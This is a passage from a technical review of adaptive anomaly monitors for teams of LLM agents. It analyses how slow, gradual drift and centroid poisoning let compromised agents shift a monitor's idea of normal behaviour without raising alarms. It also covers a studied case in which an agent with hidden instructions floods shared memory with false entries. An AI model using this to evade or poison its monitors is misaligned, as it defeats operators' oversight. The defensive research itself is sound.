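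$$\hat\mu = p\,\delta, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2}.$$

The new average reading, $\delta$, lies above the upper limit only while

$$(1-p)\,\delta > k\sqrt{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2}.$$

With a window of 200 readings, $k=3$ and a jump of four standard deviations, the condition becomes $4(1-p) > 3\sqrt{1+16p(1-p)}$. This holds until $p$ reaches about 4.1%, so the new average is outside the limits for only about eight steps. Helm and colleagues treat the window's standard deviation as constant in their analysis of this period. That simplifies the condition to $4(1-p)>3$ and gives 50 steps, about six times too many.

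Individual readings vary around their average, so each step has some probability of triggering an alarm. The table gives that probability when the new average is 4, with the limit in units of the original standard deviation.

| Readings in the window from after the jump | Upper limit | Chance that the next reading causes an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 51% |
| 20 | 5.1 | 14% |
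| 50 | 7.0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 8.7 | below 0.01% |
| 200 | 7.0 | 0.3% |

After 50 steps, alarms are rarer than they were before the jump, because the mix of old and new readings in the window has widened the limits. After 200 steps, every reading in the window comes from the new level, so the chart is as sensitive as it was at first but now treats the new level as normal. As $\delta$ grows, the condition approaches $p < 1/(1+k^2)$. With $k=3$, even an enormous jump therefore stays outside the limits for only about 20 of the 200 steps, and an operator who ignores the first few alarms may not get any more.

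One remedy is to leave any reading that triggers an alarm out of the window. An attack would then not shift the limits, and the alarms would continue. But they would also continue after a permanent legitimate change, as they do with a fixed chart. Somebody has to decide which readings belong in the window, using information beyond the readings themselves.

A large change may cause no extra alarms if it happens gradually. The window's average lags behind the current reading by an amount that depends on how fast the readings are changing, not on how far they have moved in total.

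### What Helm and colleagues prove

Helm and colleagues set two requirements for a monitor. *Adaptivity* means false alarms don't become more frequent when agents respond to real changes in their environment. *Security* means the monitor detects hostile drift. They prove that a fixed chart isn't adaptive and a sliding chart isn't secure.

If a legitimate change permanently moves the average reading beyond the fixed chart's limits, the alarms continue because the limits don't move with it. The proof's claim that the chance of an alarm at each reading approaches 1 is too strong, since the chance is 84% for a jump of four standard deviations with $k=3$. The conclusion still holds because an alarm is practically certain over many readings.

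For the sliding chart, they prove that harmful drift can exist without detection. A large enough group of compromised agents can move the team's behaviour by any amount below a certain ceiling, while the chance of an alarm stays very close to the ordinary false alarm rate. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Without an attack, the readings are independent and all come from one unchanging distribution.
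2. Extreme readings are very rare, roughly as in a bell curve.
3. Up to some limit, the expected effect on the team is proportional to the expected amount of misbehaviour.
4. The effect becomes more predictable as the number of compromised agents grows.
5. The less often compromised agents misbehave, the less the reading changes from one step to the next.

The first assumption is awkward because honest readings do drift, which is the reason for using a sliding window. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that even their simulated readings violate it, and say the results extend to some kinds of dependent readings. They assume the last three conditions without deriving them from how agents behave. The simulations make the result more believable, because gradual attacks went largely unnoticed in them even though the first assumption didn't hold.

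The paper also states that the sliding chart meets the adaptivity requirement, but the proof covers only the two failures. The table above also applies to a legitimate jump. If all five agents in a team received a database tool overnight, a sliding chart would probably raise several alarms before its limits adjusted to the change.

A natural response is to use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations over time. But Helm and colleagues show that a slow enough change still leaves too little to add up if the chart compares readings with a sliding window, and that legitimate drift adds up as well if it uses a fixed window. They suggest running a CUSUM chart beside an ordinary one, since one may catch a change that the other misses, but they haven't tested the pair.

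Helm and colleagues go on to conjecture that *no* monitor can meet both requirements against every attacker. They haven't proved this. One special case is easy, however. Let $P_{\text{learn}}$ be the distribution of everything the monitor observes while honest agents learn, and $P_{\text{attack}}$ the distribution during an attack. For any alarm rule,

$$P_{\text{attack}}(\text{alarm}) - P_{\text{learn}}(\text{alarm}) \le \text{TV}(P_{\text{attack}}, P_{\text{learn}}).$$

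TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If an attack produces exactly the observations that legitimate learning would, no detection rule can have a detection rate higher than its false alarm rate. Whether a *harmful* attack can always imitate learning this closely is an open question. The answer depends on what the monitor observes, so adding a new kind of observation may help even when changing the detection rule can't.

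*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) gives a related result for detectors that compare a current window of data with a reference window. These detectors miss some changes because the two windows look the same on average, whether the reference is fixed, growing or sliding. This qualifies Helm and colleagues' claim that a fixed chart is secure, since the chart will detect a lasting shift that is large enough but not every harmful pattern. Hinder and colleagues also show that a combination of detectors misses only the changes that every one of them misses, which supports using several charts.

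### How attackers contaminate a moving average

Network security researchers met the same problem long before LLM multi-agent systems existed. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that keeps a running average, called the *centroid*, of the data it has accepted and flags any new item farther than a distance $r$ from it. Each accepted item shifts the average, so an attacker can send items that pass as normal but pull the centroid towards a planned attack, until the attack itself falls within $r$ of the centroid.

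The difficulty of doing this depends on how much the detector remembers. Let $D$ be the distance the centroid has moved, in units of $r$, after $i$ hostile items, and let the detector start with $n$ training items. If it keeps everything, each new item counts for less than the one before, and

$$D \le \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right), \quad \text{so} \quad i \ge n\,(e^{D}-1).$$

If the detector holds the number of training items at $n$, a worst-case attack with $i$ hostile items moves the centroid by $D = i/n$, measured in multiples of $r$. With 1,000 training items, moving the centroid by $3r$ then takes only 3,000 hostile items, compared with at least 19,000 if the detector keeps every item. But a detector that keeps every item also follows legitimate change more and more slowly. The choice between the fixed chart and the sliding one involves the same trade-off.

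Kloft and Laskov then limited the attacker to a share $\nu$ of the incoming data, and the picture became much better for the defender. Each hostile item pushes the centroid outwards by at most $r/n$, while each honest item pulls it back, on average, by $Dr/n$. The push and the pull balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, which gives a ceiling on the expected displacement:

$$D \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centroid by at most about 0.05 times $r$, and one who controls 20% can move it by at most 0.25 times $r$, no matter how long the attack lasts.

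A second safeguard covers the case where the centroid moves so far that the detector starts rejecting harmless data. The operator keeps a separate set of harmless examples and regularly checks how many the updated detector would flag. If it would flag too many, the operator stops the updates and reloads an earlier, safe version.

Tests on real web requests agreed well with the theory. Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to control about 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one type, the calculated minimum was 15.2%, and in the simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

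These guarantees don't transfer easily to teams of agents. One compromised agent among five may produce 20% of the messages, more than any of the attacks on web traffic needed. The ceiling also depends on honest data continually pulling the centroid back to its original position. Under benign drift, the honest average moves too, and harmless examples collected at launch become outdated. The safety check could then block a legitimate update.

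Agents also influence one another, which visitors to a website usually don't. An honest agent may repeat what a malicious one has told it, and its messages then pull the centroid in the attacker's direction too. In the larger simulations by Helm and colleagues, honest agents did most of the spreading once the planted phrase had entered their memories. Limiting the attacker's own share of the messages may therefore protect much less than the formula suggests.

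Slow contamination can affect more than one layer of a defence. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes this danger in industrial plants, where one program detects intrusions and another decides when the first needs retraining. If an attacker alters sensor readings slowly enough, both programs can record them as normal.

### Attackers who provoke retraining

Attackers can also exploit an adaptive detector with abrupt changes. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe how false data can trigger an update when nothing real has changed, or slow an update by contradicting a real change. False data can also take up the time of the experts who label unusual cases, even if they recognise every false one.

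According to Korycki and Krawczyk, existing drift detectors can't tell real drift from hostile drift, because they measure only how much new data differ from old. Their detector learns to reconstruct recent data and limits the influence of examples that look corrupted. They report that it was robust on data streams with full labels and with few. But they assume that hostile data make up a small share of the stream, and that real changes become increasingly common while attacks come and go. A persistent attacker inside a small team of agents might break both assumptions.

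In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) tested what happens when attackers cause drift on purpose. They trained several attacking programs to get malicious network traffic past a classifier, and rewarded each program for using a different method from the others. The attackers took turns, and after each turn a defending program chose how to retrain the classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell to an average of about 35% after the attacks. Retraining usually brought it back to around 90%, and the next attacker lowered it again.

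These attackers changed numerical descriptions of network packets, and some of the changes may not correspond to packets that would work on a real network. The experiments also lasted no more than nine turns. Even so, they show why a defender must do more than notice a change. An abrupt attack is easy to see on a control chart, but retraining a classifier on that attack may not prepare it any better for the next one.

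*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that hostile drift depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers look for changes that get past it. Honest agents have no such reason to move towards a detector's weak spots, so this difference could help a defender tell an attack from legitimate change. However, most drift detectors ignore it, and the paper warns that attackers can manipulate those that work without labels.

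### Outside information that could break the tie

**Trusted labels** are the most direct option. Someone examines a sample of conversations and decides which agents were compromised, without relying on the detector's judgement. Work on network intrusion detection offers only indirect evidence for this approach. In Rivas and Piplai's *Adapting Under Fire* (2025), an attacker and a defender took turns adapting over 120 batches of data, and the defender gradually hardened its classifier by retraining it. The defender could ask analysts for labels or use automatic ones, but the reported accuracy figures don't separate the two. With automatic labels, a detector that misses a new attack will label it harmless and then be trained on that error. INFA-GUARD's developers suggest training later versions partly on its own predictions, which would create this risk.

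The labelled sample needn't be large. If attackers have affected 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected conversation. Recognising it is harder, because a poisoned memory can lead an agent to write a message that looks reasonable.

Regularly asking the agents questions with known answers would take less effort. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, the gradual attack hardly showed on the chart but lowered the honest agents' accuracy, while legitimate learning kept accuracy up. Such questions might therefore have revealed the attack to an operator. However, they recorded accuracy to measure the damage and didn't test it as an alarm. The questions would also miss any damage that didn't affect the answers to them.

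**Records of authorised changes** can explain a sudden jump. If the readings move an hour after the operator installs a new tool, the tool is a likely cause. *Praxium* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in cloud services, uses a log of software changes after each release to help engineers find the affected services when something goes wrong. This evidence comes from maintenance, where nobody is trying to hide, whereas an attacker could strike just after an update, when the operator expects unusual behaviour. In the OpenEvoShield case at deployment round 55, the new tools and the attack on shared memory arrived together, so an operator with a log could have attributed the effects of both to the tools. A log also would not explain what agents gradually learn from their own memories.

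Knowing what change to expect can still help a monitor. Hinder and colleagues used pressure measurements to look for leaks in a water network. People use different amounts of water at weekends, so a detector that compared one day with the next raised alarms every weekend. When it compared whole weeks, the weekly pattern cancelled out and it mainly detected the leak. The same method might work for teams of agents with regular workloads, but nobody seems to have tried it as a defence against attacks.

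An operator could keep a fixed reference alongside the moving one. The moving reference would show whether the team's behaviour has changed suddenly, and the fixed one would show how far it has moved since someone last checked it. A large total change without a sudden jump could be months of useful learning or a slow attack. The operator can't tell which from the fixed reference, but the size of the change can prompt someone to investigate before the old behaviour has disappeared from the records. After a satisfactory review, the operator would replace the fixed reference with a recent one.

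Kloft and Laskov tested a version of this idea by checking against saved harmless examples, but only on web traffic where the legitimate traffic didn't drift. Hinder and colleagues' result on combined detectors also supports it. For teams of agents it is still a proposal, as is adding a fixed reference to other adaptive methods, such as OpenEvoShield's moving boundary of normal behaviour. The approach also requires regular human review. If reviewers approve every change without much thought, an attacker can shift the fixed reference just as they can the sliding one, only in larger steps.

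**Causal tests** check which input led to an action, so they don't depend on whether the action looks familiar. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether the user's task would still justify an agent's tool call if outside text could supply facts but not instructions. Suppose a user asks for last month's sales and the agent queries a database for the first time. The query is new, but the task justifies it. If the agent instead follows instructions on a web page and sends the sales figures to an unknown address, the task doesn't justify the call.

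*CausalArmor* (2026) measures such influence by removing one part of the input at a time. If $x$ is the whole input, $x_{-j}$ the input without part $j$, and $a$ the agent's action, one way to write the effect is

$$\Delta_j = \log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid x_{-j}).$$

A large value means the action depends heavily on part $j$. When an untrusted part has more influence than the user's request, the system treats this as a sign of injection and turns on its defence. A new writing style or a longer report wouldn't by itself give an untrusted part that much influence, so benign drift should cause fewer false alarms than with a detector that compares embeddings.

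Both systems deal with injected instructions and the actions of individual agents. They don't address a team whose habits change over months, and they would probably have difficulty with one. If several memory entries contain the same false claim, removing one may barely change the answer, even though together they determine it. Debate poses another problem, because agents are supposed to influence one another. When A4 switches its answer after reading A3's argument, removing that argument would probably reverse the switch whether A3 was lying or had found a real mistake. A causal test can identify A3's message as the reason for the change, but someone still has to check whether the argument is correct.

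## How can the boundary of normal behaviour move without following an attacker?

A detector that flags unusual behaviour needs an up-to-date description of what is usual. OpenEvoShield stores this description as a region in embedding space and moves the region as new conversations arrive. If the region moves too slowly, honest agents with new tools keep causing alarms, but if it moves quickly, it can follow an attacker. Helm and colleagues found the same trade-off in control charts.

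### Building the boundary

Zhang and colleagues first convert the whole team's communication graph in round $t$ into a single embedding, $z^{(t)}$. From the embeddings of normal rounds they calculate a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The score of a graph is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

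$$s(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

A graph counts as normal if its score is at most $r$, a cut-off chosen so that 95% of past normal graphs fall inside the boundary.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently around 0 with variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) scores $9/4 = 2.25$, and the point (0, 1.5) scores $2.25/0.25 = 9$. If both numbers follow bell curves, 95% of normal graphs score below 5.99. A detector with that cut-off flags only (0, 1.5). This point is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is rarer because it lies 3 standard deviations away, compared with 1.5 for (3, 0).

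To move the boundary, OpenEvoShield uses an exponential moving average (EMA), which shifts a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new observation:

$$\mu^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu^{(t-1)} + \alpha\, z^{(t)},$$

$$\Sigma^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma^{(t-1)} + \alpha\,(z^{(t)}-\mu^{(t)})(z^{(t)}-\mu^{(t)})^\top.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, each update moves the mean a tenth of the way towards the latest graph. It also multiplies the weight of every older graph by $1-\alpha$, so old graphs lose influence gradually but never drop out altogether, as they would with a sliding window. The mean sets the boundary's position and the covariance sets its shape, so the boundary can stretch as well as shift.

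### Two signals and two speeds

OpenEvoShield's rate controller changes $\alpha$ from round to round, using one signal for change in normal behaviour and another for change in attacks.

The normal-side signal is

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \cos(e, \bar{e}),$$

where $e$ is an embedding of the round's "dominant message content" and $\bar{e}$ is the average embedding of normal traffic over the previous 20 rounds. A value of 0 means that the latest messages point in the same direction as recent normal ones. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the system finds the dominant content, or how it decides which recent traffic was normal.

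The attack-side signal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\Delta_{\text{att}} = D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, \hat P_{\text{att}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, \hat P_{\text{norm}}).$$

$G$ is the current graph, and the two $\hat P$ are estimates of what attacked and normal rounds have recently looked like. The paper describes this signal as a measure of closeness to attacks, but the printed formula appears to have the wrong sign. Suppose messages come in two types, in proportions of 90% and 10% in normal rounds and 30% and 70% in attacked rounds. A typical benign round then gets $0.79 - 0 = 0.79$, while a typical attacked round gets $0 - 1.03 = -1.03$. A system using this formula would retrain its attack classifiers fastest when there was no attack. The values reported in the paper's case studies do rise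 during attacks, so the formula is most likely a misprint with the two terms swapped.

Each signal then passes through a sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$\alpha_{\text{att}} = \alpha_{\text{fast}}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{att}}-\theta_{\text{att}}}{\tau}\right) + \alpha_{\min}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{norm}} = \alpha_{\text{slow}}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{norm}}-\theta_{\text{norm}}}{\tau}\right) + \alpha_{\min}.$$

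When a signal is well below its threshold $\theta$, the rate stays close to its minimum, $\alpha_{\min}$. The rate climbs as the signal passes the threshold, then levels off at either $\alpha_{\min} + \alpha_{\text{fast}}$ or $\alpha_{\min} + \alpha_{\text{slow}}$. The parameter $\tau$ sets how abruptly the rate climbs.

The paper gives working rates of 0.001 for attacks and 0.0001 for normal behaviour. These must be the rates in calm rounds, not the values of $\alpha_{\text{fast}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{slow}}$. If $\alpha_{\text{slow}}$ were 0.0001, the rate for normal behaviour could rise at most 0.0001 above its minimum, but it later reaches 0.00038.

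The argument for the gap is that attackers respond quickly to a defence while legitimate behaviour changes gradually. Zhang and colleagues chose its size by trial, without measuring how fast attacks or legitimate behaviour change. They tried five ratios, and a ratio of 10 worked best against all three kinds of attack. On prompt injection in the middle phase of their test, the defence success rate was 87.5% with a ratio of 10, 82.5% with 2 and 81.3% with 50.

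The normal-side component also includes a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that scores how normal each agent's recent messages are. It was fine-tuned on 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked conversations. According to the main text, small networks attached to the model produce three scores, which measure semantic coherence, structural regularity and consistency over time. But under the published prompt, the model would instead write out scores for normality, coherence and compliance with instructions.

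A scorer like this could be useful under benign drift, because an agent can stick to its task while using a tool that is new to the scorer. But its training data include particular attacks, so it may do worse on new ones. It also reads messages that an attacker may have written, which could contain instructions aimed at the scorer. It is unclear how much its verdict affects the final decision, since none of the formulas for that decision includes it.

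### New tools and a memory attack in the same round

The paper's most relevant case is deployment round 55, when the honest agents get new tools just as the attack on shared memory begins. The team has five agents arranged in a star. The attacker, A3, has hidden instructions to write the same false content to shared memory at least 20 times in slightly different words, so that the other agents retrieve it instead of genuine entries.

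| Round | Attack signal | Normal signal | Attack-side rate | Normal-side rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 | 3.6% |
| 55 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.0021 | 0.00038 | 3.9% |
| 56 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.0019 | 0.00026 | 4.1% |
| 58 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.0013 | 0.00013 | 3.7% |
| 61 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 | 3.6% |

The language-model scorer gives the four honest agents an average normality score of 0.87 and A3 a score of only 0.19. The defence success rate is 72.1% in round 55, the same as the paper reports for the team without a defence, and recovers to 87.4% by round 61. A simpler system that updates everything at one speed reaches a false positive rate of 18.3%.

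Zhang and colleagues conclude that the controller correctly separated legitimate change from the attack. The case can't establish that, because both changes happened and both signals rose. A better test would introduce the tools without an attack, then an attack without the tools, and check that only the matching signal rises each time. Another of their cases comes close to the second part of this test, with a new tool attack in round 45 and no new tools for the honest agents. They report that the attack signal reached 0.38 but give no value for the normal signal. It could well have risen too, since an unfamiliar attack also produces text unlike recent normal traffic.

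The attack side's lead in learning speed also narrowed when it was most needed, from ten times the normal side's speed in round 54 to about five and a half times in round 55.

### Too slow to follow the new tools

At a rate of $\alpha = 0.0001$, with one update per round, the boundary can hardly follow a change in normal behaviour. If honest graphs jump to a new position and stay there, the mean covers a share $1-(1-\alpha)^n$ of the distance in $n$ updates. That share is about 0.7% over the 70 rounds after the test's warm-up, and covering half the distance takes about 6,900 rounds. The higher rates after round 55 make little difference. For rounds 55 to 59 they add up to roughly 0.001, so the mean moves about 0.1% of the way. The paper nevertheless describes the boundary as stable by round 58.

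The covariance adapts somewhat sooner. Suppose the honest graphs in the two-number example move their centre from (0, 0) to (0, 1.5). A graph at the new centre scores 9 at first. At a constant rate of 0.0001, its score falls below 5.99 after about 445 rounds. By then the mean has moved only 4% of the way, but the variance in that direction has grown from 0.25 to 0.34, which stretches the boundary enough to include the graph. Those 445 rounds are still more than six times the 70 rounds in which OpenEvoShield reportedly kept up with the drift.

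This calculation therefore can't explain the low false positive rate. The software may update the boundary many times per round. A single team with four honest agents can't produce a false positive rate of 3.9%, so each round must include many tasks. Estimating the covariance matrix would probably also take many graphs per round. If the graph embedding has 64 numbers, as the node embeddings do, the matrix has 2,080 separate entries, far too many to estimate from 30 warm-up rounds with one graph each. With 600 to 700 updates per round, the mean could get halfway to its new position by round 59. However, the published algorithm takes one graph and updates the boundary once per round.

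The cut-off $r$ may also have moved. In the main text, $r$ is set so that 95% of past normal graphs fall inside the boundary. If "past" means the last 20 rounds, two graphs from after the change would be enough to raise it, and false alarms would soon stop. But a higher cut-off widens the boundary in every direction. In the two-number example, raising it from 5.99 to 9 also lets the first number deviate by up to 6 instead of 4.9. That extra room is unrelated to the new tools, and an attacker could use it. The appendix describes a different rule, in which the cut-off follows an EMA at the normal-side rate and would barely move.

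The language-model scorer is a third candidate, because it may recognise honest use of a new tool without any update. Removing the whole normal-side component sharply raised false alarms, but this removed both the scorer and the moving boundary, so the result can't separate their effects.

The normal signal compares new messages with a 20-round average, not with the boundary, so its fall from 0.34 to 0.07 isn't evidence that the boundary moved. The average would also have adjusted too slowly to explain the whole fall. By round 61, only six of its 20 rounds come from after the change, which by a simple calculation would lower the signal only to about 0.2. Perhaps the agents' messages were most unusual when they first tried the tools and then became more ordinary.

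This analysis uses the published formulas, and the experiments' software may differ. But anyone who builds the boundary from the paper and updates it once per round should expect it to stay almost where it was at launch.

### Raising the speed

The slow rate does protect against an attacker. Kloft and Laskov's proof for a detector with a fixed memory of $n$ items also covers the EMA for the mean, with $\alpha = 1/n$. The attacker's best move is to place each item on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. At a rate of 0.0001, an attacker who controlled every graph would need 10,000 of them to move the centre by one radius, and in 70 rounds could move it by only 0.7% of a radius. However, the slow rate also leaves honest agents with new tools outside the accepted region.

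The obvious remedy for a sluggish boundary is to raise the rate, but that would expose three weaknesses in the published design.

The boundary learns most from the rounds that deviate most, because the normal-side rate rises with deviation. The graph from round 55, when the attack starts, counts 3.8 times as much as the one from round 54. If A3's messages helped to raise the normal signal, they also increased the influence of that round. Methods designed to resist bad data usually give unusual observations less weight, or none. OpenEvoShield's rule makes sense if large deviations usually come from new tools, but an attacker can also cause a large deviation.

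The order of steps is also risky. The published algorithm updates the boundary in its fourth step and decides whether the round is an attack in its eighth, so a graph helps to set the standard by which the system then judges it. If a graph would have scored $s$ under the old boundary, its score after the update is

$$s' = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,s}{1+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,s}.$$

At a rate of 0.0001, the point (0, 1.5) scores 8.99 instead of 9. At a rate of 0.1, it scores 4.5 and falls below the cut-off of 5.99. An operator could compensate by calibrating the cut-off on scores computed in the same order, as long as the rate stays constant. But a graph that causes an alarm has already shifted the boundary for later rounds, and the algorithm has no step that undoes the shift.

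The third weakness is that the boundary stretches. Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed, but a covariance matrix grows in whatever direction the attacker pushes, so the next hostile graph can lie farther out. In the two-number example with a fixed cut-off of 5.99, 10,000 hostile graphs at a rate of 0.0001 would move the mean by about 4.5 times the original radius, instead of by one radius. Recalibrating the cut-off on trusted data could counteract this. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling for an attacker who controls a limited share of the data also assumes a fixed radius, so it doesn't automatically apply to a boundary that stretches.

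Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who know how the detector works. Such attackers would be the most likely to exploit these weaknesses.

### Deciding which rounds may move the boundary

Nobody appears to have tested safeguards for a moving boundary on a team of LLM agents, so the evidence comes from other fields.

The simplest safeguard is to score each observation against the current boundary and update the boundary only if the observation passes. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to protect software that follows objects through video from attacks that fill its memory with phantom objects until it runs too slowly for a self-driving car. The monitor keeps an exponential moving average of quantities such as the number of tracked objects, starting from trusted data and updating at a rate of 0.02. A video frame changes the average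 only if its anomaly score is below the alarm threshold and the workload is within fixed limits.

The full system cut tracking time during an attack from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds per frame. This result doesn't show how much the update rule contributed, because the system also enforces its workload limits on every frame, regardless of the monitor's output. Gu and colleagues say only that the rule limits contamination by "obvious attacks". The rule can't stop an attacker who stays just inside the threshold, which Kloft and Laskov proved is the best strategy against a moving centre.

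The same rule can also reject legitimate change. If honest graphs in the two-number example jump from (0, 0) to (0, 1.5), about 23% of them still fall inside the old boundary, so the boundary can gradually move towards them. If they jump to (0, 3), only about one in 10,000 falls inside, and the boundary stays where it is. The rule works for gradual drift, but if a new tool changes behaviour overnight, the boundary must be updated some other way, such as by having a person review a sample of the new conversations.

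Two other detectors use variations on this rule. *Adaptive NAD* (2024), which looks for unusual network traffic, retrains on examples it has labelled with high confidence. This keeps doubtful cases out of the training data, but a convincing attack may also get a confident label. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) scores new data separately from updating its model of normal behaviour, so different conditions can trigger an update. In one of its examples, the trigger is several recent anomalies. That solves the problem of the overnight jump, but an attacker could also trigger an update by repeating the same unusual behaviour.

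Delaying updates gives other evidence of an attack time to arrive. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, and checking the false positive rate before the detector learns from the data. If someone discovers a poisoned memory entry during that time, the operator can discard the affected rounds before they move the boundary. A delay alone doesn't reduce how far an attacker can eventually push the boundary, and honest agents wait longer for their new behaviour to count as normal.

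### Limiting how the boundary moves

The check on false positives has better theoretical support than the delay. Kloft and Laskov derived their simpler ceiling by assuming that the detector learns from all honest data, even data outside the boundary. When they dropped that assumption and stopped updates once the false positive rate exceeded a limit, the ceiling rose only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.256 of a radius for an attacker who controls 20% of the data and a limit of 0.5%.

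*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes an attack that such a check would probably miss. It targets face recognition systems that update their stored record of a user after each successful login. The attacker wears specially coloured glasses and submits a series of images that lead step by step from the user's face to the attacker's own. When the attacker knew the recognition network, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten submissions. The rightful user could still log in almost as easily as before, so a count of false rejections would have risen very little. The accepted region had grown to include a second face without excluding the first, and a boundary of normal behaviour that stretches could likewise admit an attacker while still accepting honest agents.

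Another option is to cap how far the boundary can move. Lovisotto and colleagues describe an earlier safeguard by Biggio and colleagues that restores the previous centre if a series of updates quickly moves it out of a permitted zone. The safeguard stopped attacks in tests, but they point out that a user who grows a beard also produces images in a new region, so it can block a legitimate update. For a team of agents, a cap on total movement since the last review would at least limit what a slow attack could achieve unnoticed. The operator would have to set the cap without knowing how much the agents' behaviour will change through legitimate learning.

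Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking the direction of movement instead. Poisoned updates all move towards the attacker's face, whereas ordinary variation moves in many directions. Their test measures the cosine similarity between consecutive updates and removes pairs whose directions are too similar. It detected more than 99% of attacks by the second submission, when the system still accepted the attacker's own face less than 6% of the time.

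The test also flagged some legitimate updates. With the threshold set so that it missed attacks and flagged legitimate updates at the same rate, that rate was between 5.4% and 7.9%, depending on the recognition network. It reached 14.6% for users who put on glasses or sunglasses, because glasses shift every image in a similar direction. A new database tool would probably shift a team of agents' messages in a similar way, so the test might work well against an attack while normal behaviour is stable, but raise false alarms after most upgrades.

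### Keeping a way back

The fixed reference suggested for control charts could also be used to check a moving boundary. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends measuring how far current inputs have moved from a trusted "golden" set of embeddings, and watching for particular kinds of request that suddenly increase without an operational explanation. OpenEvoShield could keep its launch values of $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $r$ as such a reference and give every graph a second score against them. A graph that falls inside the moving boundary but outside the launch boundary would be a good candidate for human review.

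A stored reference also lets the operator undo bad updates. The best evidence that this helps comes from image classifiers that keep adapting to unlabelled pictures whose quality changes over time. Without safeguards, their errors can compound until accuracy collapses. *RDumb* (2023) returns the classifier to its launch state at regular intervals. At one setting, the accuracy of another method that penalises large changes fell almost to chance, while the classifier with regular resets didn't collapse.

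Choosing when to reset can work even better than resetting at regular intervals. In *RDumb++*, Mishra (2026) reset the classifier when measures of drift suggested that adaptation had become harmful. This improved accuracy by two to three percentage points over regular resets in nine runs of a million images each. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) identifies bad timing and the loss of what the model has learned as the two main problems with resets, and proposes resetting only parts of the model.

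The pictures in these experiments changed without an attacker, but an attacker could try to trigger resets at a bad moment. Resets also suit systems that relearn quickly, as the classifier in *RDumb* did. If a boundary needs thousands of rounds to adapt, resetting it to its launch version would erase what it had learned from months of legitimate change, and it would start flagging every tool added since launch. An operator would do better to return to the latest reviewed copy.

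## How can a detector learn new attacks without forgetting old ones?

A moving boundary lets a detector adjust as honest agents' behaviour changes. To recognise a new kind of attack, its classifiers usually need training on examples of it, but this training can make them worse at catching attacks they could already detect.

Suppose a classifier reliably catches prompt injections, and its operator then trains it only on poisoned memories. The training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce errors on poisoned memories, even if errors on prompt injections increase. If both tasks rely on some of the same parameters, the classifier may stop catching prompt injections. Researchers call this abrupt loss of earlier skills *catastrophic forgetting*.

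In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on several versions of a handwritten-digit recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network got much worse at the first version as it learned the second. When they penalised changes to all parameters equally, it remembered the first version better but couldn't learn the second properly.

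### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' solution, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), protects each parameter according to how much the earlier task depends on it. After training on task A, they store the value $a_i$ of each parameter $\theta_i$ and estimate the parameter's importance $F_i$. While training on task B, they minimise

$$E_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2,$$

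where $E_B$ is the error on the new task and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull the parameters back to their old values, with stiffer springs for the important ones.

The importance $F_i$ is the parameter's Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

A parameter's Fisher information is large when a small change in the parameter greatly changes the probability the network gives to a label $y$ for an input $x$. Near the best parameters for task A, it also measures how sharply the error rises as the parameter moves away. Computing it requires only first derivatives, so this is practical even for large networks.

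The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the data for the two tasks,

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

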